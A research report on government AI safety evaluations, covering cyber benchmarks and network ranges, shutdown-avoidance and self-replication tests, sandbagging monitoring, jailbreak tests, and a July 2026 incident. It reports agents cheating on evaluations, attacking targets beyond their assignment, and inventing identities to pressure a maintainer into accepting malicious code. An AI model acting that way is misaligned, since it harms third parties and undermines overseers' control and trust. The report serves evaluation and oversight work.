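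Models' success on a task depended heavily on how hard it had been for people. Cybench records how far into the competition the first human team solved each challenge, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The eight tasks that Sonnet solved every time had taken the fastest team 20 minutes or less. Neither Sonnet nor o1 solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken longer than 75 minutes. These times are only a rough guide to difficulty, because team sizes varied and one of the four competitions counted only its top eight teams.

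### Human help and expert reviewers

An automated test measures what a model can do alone, but a real attacker would work with the model. UK AISI therefore also had staff help Sonnet with three tasks, to see how much assistance it needed. Staff could add hints to the prompt, or follow an attempt step by step and correct the model when it went wrong.

Even with this help, Sonnet did not finish any of the three. In one, it consistently found two of three flaws but showed no sign that it could exploit the flaw at the core of the task, even with extra hints. In another, it failed to write a working program even after staff had given it the right strategy and part of the code. In the third, it mapped the network and made a correct plan but couldn't carry it out. Sonnet could often recognise what had to be done but had difficulty doing it.

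For o1, US AISI's experts and specialists from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) read transcripts from o1 and the reference models. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the Cybench tasks were, and on what each model's strengths and weaknesses might mean for real operations of concern. The review could have shown things that a success rate can't, such as whether a failed attempt came close. However, the o1 report describes the review only as part of the method and has no section on the reviewers' conclusions.

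### What capture-the-flag scores leave out

The challenges cover only part of hacking. UK AISI did not assess social engineering, malicious code or critical infrastructure in the Sonnet evaluation, and only two tasks in the o1 evaluation involved malicious code. Most tasks were at the two lowest levels of expertise, so the 2024 results are weak evidence of whether a model could help an experienced attacker. A task can also require several skills, and a model that lacks one of them fails even if it has the others. UK AISI warns that the expertise labels do not guarantee that tasks resemble the work of people at that level, so solving apprentice-level tasks does not show that a model can do an apprentice's job.

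Another problem with public tasks is that people post solutions online. In November 2025, CAISI searched its old test records and found three cases of GPT-5 solving a Cybench challenge by looking up a published solution, and one of OpenAI's o3 doing so. It found none for the 2024 Sonnet models or GPT-4o, though it cautions that its search may have missed some. In the earlier Sonnet evaluation, UK AISI found slightly lower scores on its private tasks than on its public ones. This could mean that models had seen some of the public tasks in training, but the tasks also differed in other ways and there were too few to tell.

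The problem goes beyond published solutions. On another CAISI test, in which a model has to exploit a specific known flaw, several models achieved the required effect on the target without using that flaw. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, the list of its posts, summarises a July 2026 study that found cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is. It also raises the separate question of what agents do without being asked, since some have gone outside their assigned tasks during cyber tests.

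### How fast the scores have risen

UK AISI kept its difficulty levels after 2024, so its results can be compared across years. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. These are average success rates, so they can't be compared with the Pass@10 scores in the joint reports. In 2025, the institute also tested the first model to complete an expert-level task.

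Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute allowed up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt, 20 times its limit for the easier levels.

To measure the speed of this progress, UK AISI estimates a "time horizon" for each model, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. A task's length is how long a human expert would need to complete it, and UK AISI estimates the horizon from the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. UK AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date, which gives the time it takes for the horizon to double.

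In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, which it described as an upper bound. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.7 months as of February 2026. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Some of the change may come from the choice of period, since the February estimate starts in late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared, while the trend in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes back to early 2023.

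Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either rate would have predicted. UK AISI's six longest tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth too once the institute removed the token limit. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about two years, yet Mythos Preview appeared only about half a year after Sonnet 4.5. The comparison exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest hacking model of its time. UK AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated leap or part of a new, faster trend.

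The estimates are uncertain. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and it has few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. The curve is also based on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of those before Mythos Preview gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a non-profit that makes similar estimates for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. This makes the direction and rough speed of the trend more credible, although software engineering is only a related skill.

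UK AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models, and it acknowledges that this understates what the newest can do. Recent models gain far more from extra messages than Sonnet would have in 2024. Without the limit, however, success rates are too high for the institute to calculate a horizon.

### The simulated company network

Even an expert-level challenge tests only a few skills in isolation, while a real attack on an organisation involves many steps across many computers. UK AISI built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can sustain such an attack. The best known is "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The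 model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens in each run.

The number of steps completed is a finer measure than success or failure. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of ten runs, and it averaged 22. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. UK AISI later called this work "pre-deployment testing", which puts Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra among the American models the institute has tested before release since the joint reports of 2024.

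A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the network in six of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten runs. That range centres on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The first version had got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

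Ten runs is a small sample for comparing models. Two equally able models that each complete the network in a little under half of their runs would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The rise from three completed runs to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement on its own, though the first completion of Cooling Tower makes it more convincing. UK AISI concludes that its estimates can change noticeably with a later version of the same model. A single pre-release test can therefore be out of date even before a developer announces a successor.

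The design's main limit is that nobody defends the network. Real organisations often have staff and software that watch for intruders, and an attacker who sets off alarms may lose access. The simulated network has no such defences, and its designers built in a route to full control. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, if someone directs it to and it already has access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The institute plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its ranges, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models.

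### Exploit tests and the assessment of Kimi K3

CAISI's later cyber tests are narrower, but one is more realistic in that it uses flaws in real software. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed this test, ExploitBench, which contains 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

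The scoring gives credit for partial success. Each flaw has 16 possible achievements, ranging from reaching the faulty code or causing a crash to arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The score is the share of achievements the model reaches across all flaws. A score of 30% could mean that a model built complete exploits for some flaws, or that it got partway with many and finished none.

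CAISI paired ExploitBench with CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes the following results, with standard errors.

| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
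| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not available | 32 (estimated) |

The top two models rank differently depending on the hacking test. GPT-5.5 leads on the challenges, though within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview is far ahead at building exploits.

CAISI combines such results into one score with a method based on item response theory, which was developed for school exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so models get more credit for solving harder tasks. A gain of 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91%. CAISI can also use the method to estimate missing scores, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive from a sample of the tasks. Overall, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, an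 American model released four months earlier.

UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench and The Last Ones in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, published in July 2026. They called the assessment preliminary and ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. They compared Kimi K3 with American models whose system-level safeguards were off, and with GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June.

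Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the benchmark's highest level, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. If the 41 flaws are a fair sample, Kimi K3's true success rate at this level could still be as high as about 7%, well below the leading models' 49%.

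These scores differ from those in CAISI's own report from the same month. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's report, a large gap given the standard error of 0.9, so the set-up may have changed between the two. The American average of 76.2% is also well above the 57.2% that CAISI reported for Mythos Preview. The joint assessment's text does not name the American models, so the average may include stronger ones. It is therefore safer to compare scores within each publication than between them.

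On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Four American or other closed models had already done so, and the two most reliable had finished six and seven runs out of ten. One success in ten runs shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but gives only a rough estimate of how often. The institutes concluded, as UK AISI had about Mythos Preview, that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it access. They also repeated the warnings that the simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route to full control.

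The finding matters more for Kimi K3 than it would for a closed model because Moonshot later released the model's weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported. The licence is custom, but Moonshot can't monitor how people use the model on their own computers. The model's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting the tests.

Kimi K3's overall cyber score is less certain than those of the other models because it is based on ExploitBench alone, while theirs combine several tests. ExploitBench measures only exploit development, in one piece of software. A model that is unusually good or bad at that skill would get a misleading overall score.

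### How far open-weight models trail

Defenders can prepare in the time between a closed model's release and the arrival of an equally capable open-weight one. During that time, the closed model's developer can still watch for misuse and block users. Once the open-weight model is released, no one can withdraw it.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The institute's unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had put the gap at six to ten months. Staff measure the gap by finding the earlier closed model whose results are most similar to the open-weight model's and counting the months between their releases.

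On 70 of the institute's capture-the-flag tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to Opus 4.5, which is five months older. Each model had five attempts per task. Only eight of the tasks are expert-level, so the similarity is least certain at that level, where the most dangerous skills would appear.

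On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. UK AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell from the results why a model stops. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because the next step was too hard or because the model couldn't sustain such a long plan.

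CAISI reached the same four-month figure for GLM-5.2 with a different set of tasks, which makes the lower end of the range more credible. The Kimi K3 results also fit the range, since the model's average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 completed, and Opus 4.6 came out about five months earlier. This comparison between two publications is rough, and Kimi K3 finished the network once, which Opus 4.6 had not done when UK AISI published its Mythos Preview results.

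The estimate may exaggerate the gap slightly, because UK AISI did not tune its agents for the open-weight models. A larger uncertainty is whether the gap will hold. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched all date from February 2026 or earlier, before the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. UK AISI says it can't predict from this result whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. If they take longer to do so than they took to match Opus 4.6, the gap will widen again, even if they keep improving at the same pace.

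## Autonomy: engineering tasks and unrequested actions

To complete an attack on a simulated company network, a model needs hacking skill, but it also has to plan, notice its own mistakes and keep going without help. UK AISI calls this ability to work alone "autonomy skills" and also tests it on ordinary software tasks. Evaluators in this area also test whether a model could copy itself to another computer and whether an agent takes actions that nobody requested. A model's score on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. For example, an agent that reliably finishes long engineering tasks might never take unrequested actions, while a less capable one might take them often.

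### Why the 2024 reports tested engineering

In their joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, US AISI and UK AISI call this area "software and AI development" and give two reasons for testing it. First, developers increasingly use AI systems for tasks such as filtering training data, running and debugging experiments, and tuning a model's settings. Measuring how much of this work a model can do helps evaluators track AI progress, which is so fast that it is hard to build a solid science of AI safety. Second, the institutes worried that a general-purpose model could help someone build a specialised harmful one, such as a model for hacking, even if the general-purpose model were no use for hacking.

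The danger in this example is indirect, because someone has to want the harmful model and have the data and computing power to train it. A high engineering score therefore doesn't indicate a particular harm the way a working exploit does.

### The American test: MLAgentBench

US AISI used MLAgentBench, a public set of tasks in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning model. In one task, the agent trains a program to recognise sea creatures in underwater photographs. In others, it predicts house prices or makes a language model produce text faster.

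A hacking challenge has a right answer, but one machine-learning model can be slightly or greatly better than another, so US AISI scored the agents on a scale. It set 0% at the performance of the starting solution and 100% at the best human result on public leaderboards. Where there was no leaderboard, 100% was the highest possible value. The formula is:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best human result − starting result)

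If the starting program labels 60% of images correctly, the best human's program 90% and the agent's program 75%, the agent scores 50% because its result is halfway between the other two. US AISI counted any result below the starting program's as 0% and any result above the best human's as 100%. An agent that submitted nothing also got 0%.

US AISI used nine of the 13 tasks. It dropped the other four because they came with little or no starting code, so the agent would have spent much of its time building a first working version. It expanded the instructions and gave the agent a script to check the format of its submission. The scores therefore mostly reflect how well a model improves an existing solution, and are weaker evidence of whether it could start such a project from scratch.

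The table shows the main results from both institutes, with the best reference model in each report for comparison.

| Test (scores in %) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model in the Sonnet report | o1 | Best reference model in the o1 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI, MLAgentBench, average attempt | 57 | 46 | 48 | 49 |
| UK AISI, software engineering | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| UK AISI, machine learning | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
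| UK AISI, general reasoning | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

The new Sonnet beat its predecessor by 11 points on MLAgentBench, but the standard errors were seven and five points, and US AISI did not consider the difference statistically significant. (The Sonnet report's summary gives the predecessor's score as 48%, while its results table has 46%.) The new model had the highest average on six of the nine tasks, but it scored 10% on the task of speeding up a language model, compared with 47% for the older version.

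o1 averaged 48%, about the same as Sonnet and o1-preview. Sonnet itself had scored 57% a month earlier, so something in the test had probably changed. US AISI had raised the limit from 60 messages to 100, but it now stopped an attempt once the agent's tools had run for two hours. In the Sonnet evaluation, an attempt could in principle last ten. Training a model takes time, so the new limit may have cut off useful work. The older Sonnet fell even further, from 46% to 30%, though GPT-4o's score hardly moved. The results table for o1 also has only eight tasks, because the one on house prices is missing. This doesn't explain the drop, since Sonnet's original average on the other eight was 58%.

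Repeated attempts helped o1 much more here than on the Cybench hacking challenges. When US AISI and UK AISI counted only the best of ten attempts at each task, its average rose from 48% to 81%. Someone improving a machine-learning model can measure each version and keep the best, so the higher figure is probably closer to what a patient user would get. The 81% is slightly too high because US AISI picked the best attempt using the same data it used for scoring, but the institute judged this effect much smaller than the standard error.

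### The British task families

UK AISI put together 14 "task families", each a set of variations on one task. It adapted just over half of them from METR's tasks. The families include repairing faulty Linux servers, building a simple web service, finding bugs in small software libraries and answering research questions with a browser.

The institute sorted the task families by how long a person with at least three years' experience in the field would need. Tasks under an hour are "short-horizon" and the rest are "long-horizon". METR had timed people on many of the tasks, and experts estimated the times for the others. Only three families take an hour or more, and the longest, removing duplicates from a large dataset, takes about six hours. The collection therefore provides little evidence about the long projects that matter most for automating AI research.

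The machine-learning scores come from two task families. Sonnet's 5% is the average of its 10% success rate at fixing a faulty training run and its 0% at removing duplicates, which no model in either report managed to do. UK AISI staff read some of the attempts and found that Sonnet tried a wider range of solutions than the other models. But it never tested its programs on a small part of the data first or measured which parts of them were slow. It tended to start with a plausible solution instead of experimenting to learn more about the problem.

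On software engineering, o1 scored 17 points below Sonnet, partly because of a task family called Bugged Tools. In these tasks, the agent must answer correctly even when its tools give faulty output. o1 succeeded 24% of the time and Sonnet 72%, possibly because o1 had trouble calling tools. Without this family, their software scores would have been 54% and 66%. UK AISI's description of its tests classes Bugged Tools as general reasoning, but the software averages can be reproduced only if it is counted as software engineering.

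Individual results are unreliable because they are based on few attempts. Sonnet's success rate on one long task was 20% in the November report and 60% in the December one. UK AISI also acknowledged in the Sonnet report that it had not run some tasks the intended number of times, and that it might have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model.

For o1, the institute added a task family called Avoid Shutdown, which it again classified as software engineering. The agent must ensure that a program writes a certain value to a file after the agent itself has stopped running, while an adversary tries to prevent this. o1 succeeded in 11% of single attempts and Sonnet in 21%. With ten attempts, the figures were 57% and 71%. The agent was following instructions, so the scores measure its ability to get around a shutdown, not whether it would try to do so unasked. This skill has more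 to do with human control over AI than with ordinary programming, and the heading "software engineering" makes it easy to overlook.

### Software engineering in CAISI's reports

CAISI's later reports use software engineering mainly to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. NIST's announcement of the first DeepSeek evaluation listed these results under performance and reported the widest gaps in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The GLM-5.2 report groups software with science and mathematics under "Overall Capabilities", while cyber has its own section. The 2024 concern that a general model could help build a harmful one does not appear there.

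CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on two sets of software tasks. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 489 real problems from open-source projects, in which the agent has to change the code so that it passes a series of tests. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, requires the agent to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The results, in per cent with standard errors, were:

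| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |

GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test but 36 points behind on the private one. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on PortBench and some other tests than the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report suggested. These gaps may exist because developers concentrate on well-known public benchmarks, or because the public problems ended up in the training data. The two tests also involve different work, so a model could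 do better on one even if neither explanation is true.

The private test helps check developers' claims, but it doesn't cover everything the institutes measured in 2024. Neither PortBench nor SWE-bench Verified requires an agent to train or improve an AI model, and CAISI doesn't list MLAgentBench among its benchmarks for GLM-5.2. The report therefore covers the "software" half of the 2024 area but leaves out "AI development", the half more closely tied to the stated risk. A strong programming score may still mean that a model could help build a harmful system, but readers have to infer this themselves.

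### Longer tasks and self-replication in British reports

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI tests "autonomy skills" with simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model makes working copies of itself on other computers. AI research skills could speed up AI development dramatically, and self-replication could make a model hard to shut down.

In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they succeeded more than 40% of the time. These figures combine results without naming the models, so they don't show where Sonnet or o1 stood. They also cover only well-defined tasks, while much real engineering involves working out what the task is. The software around a model can greatly improve its performance. On SWE-bench in late 2024, the best agents built by outside developers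 were almost 40% more successful than the strongest model in a basic agent. The joint reports of that period used fairly simple agents, so they may have understated what users could achieve.

The self-replication figures come from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that UK AISI developed. The evaluations cover skills that a model would need at different stages of self-replication, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing capacity from a cloud provider. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20. The best model from early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

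Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to them. To replicate, a model would have to complete all of these steps in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The tests are also simpler than the real actions, and UK AISI considered models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

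RepliBench measures whether a model can do the tasks involved in copying itself when told to, but UK AISI defines the danger as a model copying itself without an explicit prompt. In December 2025, the institute wrote that there was no evidence yet of models attempting this spontaneously.

UK AISI had also found no spontaneous "sandbagging", which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging would undermine every capability score in the government reports. Models can do it when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. To look for unprompted cases, UK AISI ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of past tests. It found no model that wrote about intending to underperform, although a few noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The monitor reads only a model's output and written reasoning, so it would miss underperformance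 that left no sign in either.

### Unrequested attacks in simulation

UK AISI had begun publishing tests of unrequested actions a month earlier, with its post on three Anthropic models. In April 2026, it published an update on how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software to reach the people who rely on it.

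The institute tested the pre-release version in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's rate is more than four times as high. If both models had the same number of runs, each had at least 48, the smallest number that gives these two percentages, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. With 48 runs each, the gap would be about three standard errors if the runs were independent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a rate from one kind of scenario does not measure how often the model would attack in normal use, especially since the public version has its classifiers on.

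The British result seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that, overall, its alignment evaluations showed Astra to be less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both could be correct, because OpenAI was describing an average over many kinds of test, and a model can improve on average while getting worse in one situation. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. The British result is probably more relevant to someone deciding whether to let Astra work on software with little supervision, because it concerns a specific and serious kind of failure.

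### The live incident of July 2026

A model might behave differently in a simulated attack than it would if it believed that real people would suffer. An accident during one of UK AISI's cyber tests provided some evidence on this. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations while trying to solve a simulated hacking challenge. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) dates the disclosure to 4 August and reports that a second testing organisation announced similar findings the same day.

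UK AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it usually did in cyber tests. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The institute stopped the runs within about an hour, then reviewed all the records.

It found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

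| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs included at least one such action. This is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would do it again, because most of the actions belonged to one long sequence by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used. The other five models had no cases, but this is only weak evidence that they are safer, since they averaged only nine runs each.

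In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The agent also sent messages to real people and left instructions that it thought other AI tools might follow. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but noted that harm had sometimes been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

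The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from their test environment. It had also not told them what they were forbidden to do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. These conditions partly explain the result, but some agents went outside the task even when they had the information they needed to solve it properly.

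How worrying this is depends partly on whether the agents knew they were targeting real people. UK AISI's evidence was mixed, and the institute could not say when an agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. An agent that believed everything was part of the exercise would have made a dangerous mistake, but it would not have knowingly deceived anyone. Agents can sometimes work out a good deal about their surroundings. In a separate experiment in April 2026, an open-source agent in a sealed-off UK AISI test environment identified the institute by name despite measures to prevent this.

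The British case is unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the power of the developers' models, though Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised the technical report, noted that some commentators suspected one. UK AISI published an account of its own failures, including its lack of live monitoring, and GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. UK AISI also planned an outside review by METR, and in October it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

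### Whether American reports test for this

None of the seven American reports in the table at the start, including the three joint ones, contains a test of unrequested actions. The GLM-5.2 report covers overall capabilities, cyber, agent security and safeguards, but its agent security tests are about hijacking, not what an agent does when nobody interferes with it.

The closest American publication is *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog. It draws on CAISI's search of old test records, in which CAISI found GPT-5 and o3 looking up published solutions to Cybench challenges. In a sense, this was unrequested behaviour. The post also discusses SWE-bench Verified, whose problems are real past faults in open-source software, so an agent with internet access may be able to find the repaired code. CAISI was concerned that such shortcuts make test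 scores misleading. Unlike UK AISI with Astra, it did not build scenarios to find out when an agent would go beyond its instructions.

CAISI found the Cybench shortcut only in OpenAI models, and in none of the three Chinese models it checked. Four cases are too few to show that Chinese models behave better, and weaker agents may be less likely to find a solution online. The British behaviour reports in the table cover only Anthropic and OpenAI models. So neither government's reports on named models include a test designed to show what unrequested actions open-weight Chinese agents take.

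## Safeguards: jailbreak tests and agent hijacking tests

Evaluators often measure hacking and engineering ability with a model's outer protections switched off. In normal use, developers train their models to refuse some requests and may add separate filters, so what a criminal can get from a model also depends on how well these safeguards work. US AISI and UK AISI tried to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. CAISI has since run similar tests on Chinese models and added tests of agent hijacking, in which an outsider tries to turn a user's agent against the user.

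### What a safeguard test measures

In a jailbreak test, evaluators send a model a list of harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak, and examine the responses. The basic measure is compliance, the share of requests that the model answers. UK AISI reports it as Compliance@N, the share of requests that the model complies with in at least one of N attempts.

A model may comply with a harmful request but give an answer too vague or inaccurate to use, so evaluators also grade the quality of the answers. Some jailbreaks get a model to answer everything but make its answers worse. To detect this, evaluators can apply the same jailbreak to harmless questions with known answers and compare the model's score with its score without the jailbreak.

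In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI chose requests that look malicious and that models generally refuse, and measured whether the model still refused them under attack. They did not try to decide which requests a model should refuse, because they considered this often subjective and because it depends on each developer's policies and each country's laws. They also declined to draw conclusions about the model's overall risk, since many requests that could lead to harm also have innocent purposes, and these tests can't measure the many ways of preventing misuse that lie outside the model.

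### The British tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

UK AISI used four sets of questions and tasks. From HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, it took those on illegal activities, cybercrime, and chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Criminal Activity is a private set of 115 requests that the institute wrote with advice from the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for policing and security, which suggested new wording for some requests and proposed others. These are requests for direct help with a crime, rather than for information that a criminal might find useful. For Sonnet, UK AISI used 46 of them, which concern more ordinary police matters than the engineered pathogens and network intrusions in the rest of the report: 19 on suicide, self-harm or harm to others, 19 on illegal purchases or sales, and eight on fraud and identity theft.

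AgentHarm, which UK AISI developed with the security company Gray Swan AI, tests agents on malicious tasks that require using several tools in turn, such as tasks involving fraud or terrorism. The tools are imitations, so the agent can't hurt anyone, but this also makes the tasks easier than real ones. The fourth set, GPQA, contains difficult but harmless science questions, which UK AISI used to check whether a jailbreak had made the model less capable.

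For the question sets, a second language model judged whether each response complied. For each combination of model, question set and attack, staff reviewed at least 80 randomly chosen responses that the judge had marked as compliant. They agreed with the judge more than 95% of the time, or more than 90% for the main attack on the new Sonnet. With five attempts per request, the judge had five chances to mark a refusal as compliant by mistake, so staff also checked at least one response for every request that counted as answered. Staff checked only responses marked as compliant, so they would not have caught harmful answers that the judge had marked as refusals.

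UK AISI developed its main attack for the older Sonnet, using a publicly known strategy, and did not adjust it for the newer version. It also tried two other public attacks with little or no change. The table shows compliance for both versions.

| Attack and test (compliance in %) | Older Sonnet | New Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Main attack, HarmBench, one attempt | 98.7 | 77.8 |
| Main attack, Criminal Activity, one attempt | 97.1 | 71.8 |
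| Public attack A, HarmBench, one attempt | 25.0 | 35.7 |
| Public attack A, HarmBench, five attempts | 35.7 | 60.7 |
| Public attack B, other requests, 20 attempts | 53 | 19 |

With five attempts, the main attack got the new Sonnet to comply with 97.8% of the HarmBench requests and 85.3% of the Criminal Activity requests. As on Cybench, the extra attempts added less than they would have if every request had been equally likely to succeed. In that case, the Criminal Activity figure would have been 99.8%, so Sonnet must have resisted some requests much more consistently than others. UK AISI suggests that its attacks worked less well on the Criminal Activity requests because it had designed the attacks for technical questions, which are more common in HarmBench.

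The attack cost the model almost nothing in ability. Its accuracy on GPQA was 60.6% without the attack and 60.1% with it.

The new Sonnet looks more robust than its predecessor against the main attack and public attack B, but less robust against public attack A. UK AISI warns that a lower score for the new version may only mean that the attack did not transfer well, since attacks usually work best on the model they were made for. The rise from 35.7% to 60.7% under public attack A may also reflect only a few requests. If the test used 28 requests, the smallest number that fits the percentages, the difference was seven. The table is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic had made the new version safer or less safe.

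Agents were just as vulnerable. A simple attack raised the new Sonnet's compliance rate on AgentHarm from 12.9% to 84.4%. The "harm score", which also reflects how well the agent did the task, rose from 5.8% to 70.6%. When the model complied, it did about as well with the attack as without it, but this comparison is uncertain because it so rarely complied without the attack. The new version was no better than the old one at the tasks it agreed to do. Staff found that it often failed to look up web pages, or explained why a tool was returning errors instead of trying something else.

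UK AISI concluded that Sonnet's safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person from getting answers to malicious requests. It added that earlier research had found the same weakness in other public AI systems, so the result did not reflect especially badly on Anthropic.

### The American test of the same model

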